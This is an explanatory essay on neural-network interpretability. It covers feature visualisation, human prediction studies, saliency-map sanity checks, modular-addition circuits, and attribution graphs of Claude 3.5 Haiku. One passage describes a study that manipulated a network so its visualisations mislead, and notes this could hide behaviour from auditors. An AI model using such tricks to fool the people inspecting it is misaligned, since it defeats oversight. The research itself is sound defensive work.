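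Researchers choose penalties by looking at the resulting pictures. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, a 2022 paper on networks that classify brain scans, tried several penalties to get meaningful pictures and set $\lambda$ to 10. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that made the method popular, orders the penalties by strength. Weak penalties suppress fine detail, including genuine edges. Strong penalties use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. They give the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the second model.

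The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out in an essay that researchers kept the changes to the method that made its pictures more intelligible. Clear pictures are therefore poor evidence that the units themselves are intelligible. The essay adds that nobody has ruled out that networks use the fine patterns removed by the penalties to classify real photographs. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) likewise describes the penalty as an interpretation made before anyone looks at the picture.

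Recent work has the same difficulty. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the network. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, and made several images for a brain area that responds to faces. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye, which again selects for readability.

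Despite this, the pictures can suggest hypotheses worth checking. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, the image for one unit had two eyes under downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture and colour, which no one would have expected from the first picture alone. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could have shown everything it responded to.

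### What people can predict from the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the pictures with a version of the simulation test in which people predict the response of one part of a network instead of its output. Ten participants saw reference images that activated part of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With no reference images, they did little better than chance. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic ones from feature visualisation, and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the reference photographs than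 with the synthetic images.

A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs, and people who knew about this type of network did no better than laypeople. The photographs may have helped more because the test images were also photographs, so people could match them by general resemblance. But this advantage is relevant in practice, because people usually want to know how a network responds to ordinary images.

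In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to find out whether people can interpret units more easily in larger and more accurate networks. They tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine models and collected about 76,000 usable answers from online workers. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. No model's units were easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest, and photographs helped more than synthetic images for every model.

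These scores came from the easiest possible test, which used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. The photograph that activated the unit more strongly still did so more than about 99% of photographs. Accuracy fell sharply when people were given natural reference images, and fell close to 50% when they were given synthetic ones. People could recognise the unit's most extreme responses but could not predict much about the rest of its behaviour.

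The task also overstates what people learn from the strongly activating images. In a control experiment, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced those images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would give 50%, but people scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the options. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%, but subtracting each network's control score reverses the order.

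Colin and colleagues designed two tests that people could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature was active in them. In one test, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few of several thousand directions. Researchers hope that each direction has a single meaning, unlike the unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

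| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

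A click score of 50 corresponds to a spot with average activation, and 100 to the spot with the highest activation. The four general-purpose models all scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, as it was with written explanations from language models.

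The models' accuracy at classifying images did not significantly predict how readable their features were. The best predictor of the click score was how concentrated a feature's activity was in a small part of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But this correlation comes from only six models, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units. Participants always saw the synthetic image together with photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the synthetic image helped.

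### Pictures unrelated to a unit's normal work

Even a picture that people read correctly may mislead them about the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs but had a doughnut as its feature visualisation. They added a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation, which are easy to recognise because they begin as noise and never look natural. The classifier let through only the signal from a feather unit when the input was a photograph, and only the signal from a doughnut unit when it was synthetic.

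The same trick worked on every unit in the network's last layer, and lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relied on feature visualisation.

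Most networks haven't been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one, GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured the similarity of the activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the network's layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third. The synthetic image therefore activates the "cat" output largely by a different route from a photograph of a cat, much as some interventions put a network into a state that no real input would produce.

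A better penalty could make the routes more similar, but feature visualisation would still only find where a unit's response is highest or lowest. Two units can share those points but differ everywhere else. Suppose an input $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. One unit computes $x$ and another computes $\max(0,\; 10x - 9)$. Both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so feature visualisation could show the same two inputs for both. But at $x = 0.8$, the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0.

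Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, these extreme points do not guarantee that someone can tell even whether the response to a new input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. People could often do this in the easy version of Borowski's task because the test images were themselves extreme. A picture may still help with a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs.

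### Saliency maps of a randomised network

Saliency maps are heatmaps like those in the husky and fox experiments. People easily find them convincing, because a map that highlights the bird in a photograph seems to show that the network is using the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map each time. A map that stays the same after all the trained weights are gone can't explain what the network learned. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network.

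Some other maps changed numerically but still looked right. One method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a brightness of 0, so the product there is 0 and the map can only highlight the digit, even when the weights are random. Someone looking at the map might conclude that the network was using the shape of the digit.

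Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer, even though the label had nothing to do with the shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It argues that the results depend on the images, because any reasonable map will highlight the object when there is only one. The paper trained networks to label just one object in images containing several. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new kind of map, which changed considerably when the weights were randomised. Passing the test shows that a map depends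 on the weights, but people may still be unable to predict anything from the map, as happened with the foxes.

### Flattening many dimensions to two

Other pictures show how a network's activations for different inputs are arranged. If a layer has 100 units, its activations for one input are 100 numbers, which specify a point in a 100-dimensional space. Inputs that produce similar activations are close together in this space. Barez and colleagues trace such pictures back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted how the state of a small network moved as it processed a sentence word by word.

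Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points are most spread out. A flat picture keeps two of these directions and drops the rest. Straight lines stay straight, unless they shrink to a point, and midpoints stay midpoints. Distances can shrink but never grow, so two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are on the page. Points that look close together may be far apart in a direction that the picture leaves out.

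Some arrangements can't be drawn accurately on a page. Suppose the digit network's last hidden layer keeps all ten digits equally far apart. On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, so any drawing has to put some digits closer together than others. A reader might then expect the network to confuse those digits, even though the closeness comes only from the drawing.

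Methods such as t-SNE stretch and bend the arrangement to keep near neighbours together. The resulting clusters are often clearly separated, but their sizes and the gaps between them may mean very little. Offert treats flattening, like the penalty in feature visualisation, as an interpretation that people make before they look.

### Adding numbers on a clock face

Flat pictures were much more informative for a network that learned modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

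In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training. It first memorised these pairs, then after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also began to get nearly all the others right. Nanda and colleagues found that it had arranged the numbers in circles and was adding them by rotation.

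On a clock face, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs and $w$ is the angle for one step. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or any number of full turns. For 9 + 5, the score is 1 for $c = 2$, about 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side of the clock.

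The network has no direct way to add angles. It represents each number by its coordinates on the circle, a cosine and a sine, and combines them by multiplication:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

With 113 numbers, one circle would leave the best answers almost tied. If each step were 1/113 of a turn, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network uses five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. On the first circle, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, because eight steps of 14/113 make almost one full turn. They also score 0.998 there, but much less on some of the other circles. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and these wrong answers score about 1.4.

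Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to confirm that it uses the circles. When they removed the five circles' frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. A sum of the five cosine scores also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

Someone who knows this picture can predict things they would not expect from the arithmetic alone. For example, if only the first circle remained, they should expect many of the network's wrong answers to be off by 8 rather than 1.

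### Two algorithms on the same circle

Networks that arrange numbers in a circle can use different methods to add them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59, and both arranged the numbers in circles. One was a standard transformer, which added by rotating around the circle, as Nanda's network did. The other had fixed attention weights, so it could not use attention to multiply its inputs. It used a different method, which they call the "pizza" algorithm.

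This network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre towards 7. For 7 + 7, which also gives 2, the midpoint is at 7 itself, and for 12 + 2 it lies towards 1. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7. Every other answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into slices.

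The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the exact centre, where all the lines cross. So is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 12. The formula for the scores includes an extra factor that captures this weakness:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The factor is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4. With the rotation method, all three sums are equally easy. Someone who saw the circle and assumed that the network rotates around it would therefore be wrong about which sums are difficult.

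Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by keeping one circle and removing the others. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's outputs, and the rotation formula about 75%. With only one circle, this network got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A flat picture of the first circle would have left out the other two, which correct most of the mistakes the network makes with one circle.

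The two algorithms are easier to choose between than the many explanations that fit the small "exclusive or" network, because they predict different outputs when only one circle is left. They may also have more in common than these differences suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different circuits and different numbers of frequencies, and argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers them. Even if that is true, the difference still matters in practice, because a person who wants to know whether 10 + 4 is harder than 9 + 5 needs the detailed version.

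### Circles and helices in language models

Large language models also contain curved arrangements, although nobody trained them specifically on modular addition. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that in several language models the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. When they moved an activation to a different point on the circle during questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the model's answer changed to match, so the circle was part of how the model found the answer.

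In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models represent whole numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by a version of the clock method. A flat picture of a helix looks different depending on the viewing angle. If one turn of the coil covers ten numbers, then 3, 13 and 23 fall on the same spot when viewed from the end, which could make it seem that the model doesn't distinguish them. Viewed from the side, the numbers are separate, but the coil looks like a wave rather than a circle.

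## Diagrams of how a network produces an output

A plot of activations can show that a network arranges numbers in a circle without showing how it adds them, which is why the clock and pizza algorithms are easy to confuse. To see how the network produces an output, people need a diagram of its parts and how they affect one another, like the diagrams engineers draw of machines.

### Kelvin's test and quantum physics

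Lord Kelvin said in lectures in Baltimore in 1884 that the test of understanding something is whether one can make a mechanical model of it. De Regt, in *Kelvin's dictum revived*, argues that this test is still useful outside fundamental physics, in sciences that explain things by mechanisms, such as biology. A mechanism here is a set of organised parts whose interactions produce some behaviour. Scientists usually draw mechanisms because a drawing directly shows how the parts fit together, while a reader has to work this out from sentences. De Regt adds that a drawing gives understanding only if people can see from it how the mechanism produces the behaviour, and so predict what the system will do.

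On this view, the mechanism need not be real. Ludwig Boltzmann admitted in the 1890s that mechanical models no longer described physical reality, but he argued that physicists could still use them to understand phenomena. De Regt agrees. However, a drawing of a mechanism that isn't real can mislead people in the same way as the false squaring explanation.

People can also understand a theory without pictures. In *Visualization as a tool for understanding*, de Regt (2014) argues from the history of quantum physics that visualisation is effective but not necessary. Physicists learned to reason about atoms even though they could no longer picture electrons circling a nucleus like planets. *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories*, also by de Regt, builds on Heisenberg's use of the German word *Anschaulichkeit*. The word ordinarily refers to what people can visualise,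 but in 1927 Heisenberg applied it to any theory whose experimental consequences physicists can grasp qualitatively in simple cases. De Regt's own criterion for intelligibility is very close to this.

Philosophers disagree about whether Feynman diagrams count as pictures of a mechanism. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, both can vanish and leave two heavier particles, a muon and an antimuon. In the simplest diagram of this process, two lines meet at a point, a wavy line connects that point to a second one, and two more lines leave the second point. The wavy line stands for a "virtual" photon, which nobody can detect. Physicists calculate with the diagrams by translating each one into a term of a long sum. According to *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams* (Weingarten, 2025), most philosophers of physics conclude that a single diagram represents only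 its term in the sum, because particles don't follow exact paths, virtual particles may not exist, and every process requires a sum of many diagrams.

Weingarten replies that physicists often discuss a process using one or two diagrams and no calculation. She treats these diagrams as idealised models that help people understand what could happen. For example, each point where lines meet in a diagram of an electromagnetic process multiplies the corresponding term by a small number, so a physicist can expect a process to be rarer, other things being equal, if its simplest diagram has more of these points. This inference holds whether or not the wavy line represents anything real.

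### Following a pulley system in the mind

The psychologist Mary Hegarty showed people drawings of pulley systems and asked, for instance, whether the middle pulley would turn anticlockwise when someone pulled the rope. She reports in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) that people worked out the motion one part at a time. They took longer to answer about the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest for the lower one. If they had pictured the whole system moving at once, as a real one does, they should have been equally quick to answer about any part. Their eyes also moved to the part in question and to parts nearer the pulled end of the rope, but not to parts further along.

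People with low spatial ability also made most of their mistakes about parts later in the chain, as Hegarty reports in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*. She reproduced this with a computer model that had limited memory. The model worked out every part of a two-pulley system when it could hold four items, but when it could hold only three, it stopped before the second pulley unless it discarded parts it no longer needed. People can save memory by drawing arrows on the diagram as they go. When Hegarty and a colleague allowed this, only about half the participants did it. Among participants with low spatial ability, those who made notes made fewer errors, though the notes may not be the whole reason, since participants chose whether to make them.

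These results suggest that network diagrams will be hard to use. A simple pulley system has one main chain of causes, but a network has many parallel paths. If a diagram has three layers of ten units, and each unit affects every unit in the next layer, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths through it. A reader could work through it layer by layer, but would have to remember ten values at a time. Each new value would depend on all ten, some of which may raise it while others lower it.

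Readers of a network diagram also lack the experience that helps them understand machines. In an experiment Hegarty describes, people judged whether water would pour first from a wide glass or a narrow one as both tilted. They did badly when they answered from what they knew, but were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass until they imagined the water pouring. They tilted the glass further when they imagined molasses. Nobody has handled the parts of a neural network, so a reader can learn about an arrow only from its labels and numbers.

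### A circuit that detects cars

Some small parts of a network are easy to follow in a drawing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to cars in one of the later middle layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In the paper's diagram, this car unit takes input from three units in the previous layer, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each position in the patch of image that the car unit covers. The weights from the window unit are positive at the top of the patch and negative at the bottom, and those from the wheel unit are the other way round. The car unit therefore responds most strongly to windows above wheels.

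A reader can use this to predict how the unit responds to an upside-down photograph of a car. Suppose that a window or wheel adds 2 in the right place and subtracts 1 in the wrong place. An upright car then scores 2 + 2 = 4, while an upside-down car scores −1 − 1 = −2, which the unit turns into zero. The real weights are different, but their signs are enough to predict a weaker response, as long as the window and wheel units still recognise their objects upside down.

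Olah and colleagues also passed something like Kelvin's original test. They built a replacement for a group of curve-detecting units by setting all its weights by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

But one layer after the car circuit, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. It also makes the arrows in a diagram ambiguous, because a rise in such a unit's activation could mean either a dog or a car. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible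 connections.

### How to make an attribution graph

Units in language models often have several unrelated meanings too. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a way to draw diagrams from more readable parts. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output for one prompt, and how much each contributed to the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make one as follows:

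1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using features that are nearly always zero. The largest one for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each word or piece of a word.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Hold its attention weights fixed, and add "error nodes" for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so that the replacement gives exactly the model's output for that prompt.
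3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role.
6. Change some of these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the third step, the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

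$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection for this prompt. Because attention is fixed, contributions simply add up. Suppose that a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while another feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. They contribute 2 and −0.6, so together they raise the input to the "Austin" feature by 1.4.

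Removing features makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. With the usual settings it had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and with 27 nodes the score fell to 0.58. Other graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after features are removed, so the researchers group nodes by hand. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", they combined three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts into one box, because only the initial D mattered for the acronym.

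The choice of transcoder also affects how easy the graph is to follow. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can act directly on every later layer. In one comparison, this shortened the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps, with a separate transcoder for each layer, to 2.3. Hegarty's results suggest that people will make fewer mistakes with the shorter chains. But the shorter graph can misrepresent the model. For a prompt that compares Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen, the layer-by-layer graph has features for Copenhagen and Denmark that repeatedly strengthen each other, which the shorter graph does not show.

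### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". On another path, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also support "Austin". A third path runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

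People can predict "Austin" without the graph, just as they can predict "Mary" in the indirect-object sentences, so the graph is useful mainly when someone changes a part inside the model.

| Change inside the model | What a reader of the graph would expect | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Weaker Texas features, but still a capital as the answer | Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
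| Suppress the features that promote capitals | An answer that is not a capital | Gave answers that were not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | "Sacramento" | Answered "Sacramento" |

For the last change, the researchers took the California features from a run with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This method is similar to activation patching, but it uses groups of labelled features. When the replacement was not an American state, the researchers sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer.

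These results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, especially because the researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects. But the tests are fairly coarse. The researchers often suppressed features by giving them negative values, which could put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. They usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. For some features in early layers, the procedure guarantees that the effects agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

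The shortcut also limits what people can predict from the arrows alone. After the swap to California, Dallas still supports "Austin" directly, so a reader can't be sure the model will output "Sacramento" without knowing how strong the two paths are.

The graph for 36 + 59 has a similar limit. One path works out the last digit of the answer and others work out its approximate size, so a reader can expect that disrupting the last-digit path will give a wrong answer that is still in the nineties. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. A reader could use the graph to predict the first digit of both answers, but not reliably the last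 digit.

Lindsey and colleagues describe such parallel mechanisms as "the rule, not the exception". When the model names the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one path leads from Jordan to basketball, and another starts from the word "sport" and supports sports in general. People will probably find these graphs harder to follow than a pulley system, even after the researchers reduce hundreds of features to a few boxes.

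### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. A trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Anthropic's summary of the work gives an estimate of a few hours, even for prompts with only tens of words.

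The replacement is also imperfect. The largest transcoder's error in reproducing the feed-forward layers was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without prompt-specific corrections, the small model's replacement predicted the same next word as the model itself about half the time on a fairly hard set of prompts, which the model got right with less than 80% confidence.

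The graphs predict the effects of changes better over fewer layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A long chain in the graph is therefore less likely to match the original model, and it is also harder for a person to follow.

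The most serious omission is attention. The graphs show what information moves from one word to another, but not why. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model probably attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year. An attribution graph would probably explain little about the indirect-object sentences either, because the model solves them largely by choosing which name to attend to.

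The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity is important to the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. A question about Michael Jordan turns them off, so they don't appear in its graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Error nodes can hide the mechanism as well. When the model refused a request for malware that had been written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

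Even a graph without these gaps would only partly explain the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone. A contribution of 2 from Texas to "Austin" measures the strength of the influence on this prompt. A reader can't use it to predict what would happen if the Texas feature were twice as active, since other features might switch on or off. The paper's own graphs use components of the network's weights instead of a transcoder's features, but they have the same limitation.

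### Graphs for readers who did not make them

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for making the graphs and a website for exploring them. Since then, much of the work has been on automating the labelling, which takes hours by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Other researchers have tried to make the model itself easier to draw. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that they use fewer attention connections. But its graphs still hold attention fixed, and they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

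In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini describe and group the features, which cost about five cents for a small graph. They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using the small open model Gemma 2, and found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. But on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

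To compare these groups with groups made by people, Patel and colleagues gave another language model a description of a group and asked which of ten features belonged to it. The model was right 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of written descriptions that the test used. Both kinds scored about 82% when the task was to pick out texts that activated the group.

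Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a simulation test in *ADAG*. They grouped units in the model Llama 3.1 8B that were active on questions about state capitals, then had language models use a description of each group to predict which words in the prompt activated it and which answers it promoted. For the prompt words, predictions from human and automatic descriptions were about equally good, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 with the true values. For the answers, predictions from automatic descriptions were better, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for human descriptions.

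Both studies used language models as readers, and in Hong and Roth's experiment language models gained much more from explanations than people did. Both also tested descriptions of separate groups, not whether a reader could follow the arrows between them. Researchers could test that with people by giving some participants the Dallas graph and others only the prompt, then asking everyone what the model will answer after a change to one group in the graph. Many people would guess "Sacramento" from the words "replace Texas with California" alone, so the test would also need cases where the paths compete, such as the two changes to 36 + 59.

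## Comparing language models with text predictors, characters and people

Most people who use a language model never see a diagram of its mechanism, but they still have expectations about what it will do. Many of these expectations come from comparing the model with something familiar, such as phone autocomplete, an actor, a knowledgeable colleague or a brain. A comparison is quicker to learn than an attribution graph, and people can apply it to any prompt, but it can be wrong in ways they don't notice.

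### How analogies lead to predictions

In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties of two compared things into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the properties they share, the negative analogy of those on which they differ, and the neutral analogy of those nobody has checked yet. When physicists compare a gas with billiard balls, motion and collisions belong to the positive analogy and colour to the negative. New predictions come from the neutral analogy. If a prediction is false, like the prediction that a sealed can of gas loses its pressure overnight, the property it was based on moves to the negative analogy.

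Hesse's groups give no hint about which unchecked properties are likely to be shared. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules for which ones people carry over. According to Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, these rules depend on the form of people's knowledge and not on its subject. An analogy matches objects in a familiar domain, the base, with objects in a less familiar one, the target. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the base match $t_1$ and $t_2$ in the target, people carry over the relations between them:

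$$R(b_1, b_2) \;\rightarrow\; R(t_1, t_2).$$

An analogy leaves out attributes, which are properties of a single object. When an atom is compared with the solar system, the nucleus matches the sun and an electron matches a planet. The relations "attracts" and "revolves around" carry over, but the sun's yellow color does not, because it is an attribute.

"Is hotter than" is also a relation, yet people don't expect a nucleus to be hotter than its electrons. Gentner explains this by people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) illustrates this with the law of gravity, $F = Gmm'/r^2$. If the force between two bodies falls while their masses stay the same, the distance between them must have grown. The same inference works for the electrical force between two charges. Temperature plays no part in either law,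 so people don't carry "is hotter than" over to the atom.

Collins and Gentner (2003) add that an analogy carries over how the parts of a system interact, which gives people a mental model they can run to generate predictions. But those predictions may be false. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, "revolves around" is part of the connected system of relations, but electrons don't circle a nucleus the way planets circle the sun. Gentner and Gentner therefore treat each relation carried over as an attempt, which people have to check against what they know about the target.

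### Electricity as flowing water or a moving crowd

People often say that electricity "flows", but they might not be reasoning about water. Gentner and Gentner looked for problems on which different analogies should lead to different mistakes. They started with a circuit of one battery and one resistor, a part that restricts the current. By Ohm's law, the current is the voltage divided by the resistance. They then added a second battery or resistor, in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

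| Added part | Effect on the current | Picture of flowing water | Picture of a moving crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Doubles | A reservoir on top of another doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure | No clear equivalent of a battery |
| Battery in parallel | Stays the same | Two reservoirs side by side have the same height as one | No clear equivalent of a battery |
| Resistor in series | Halves | Two obstacles reduce the flow | Everyone has to pass through two gates |
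| Resistor in parallel | Doubles | Easily mistaken for two obstacles that reduce the flow | Two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

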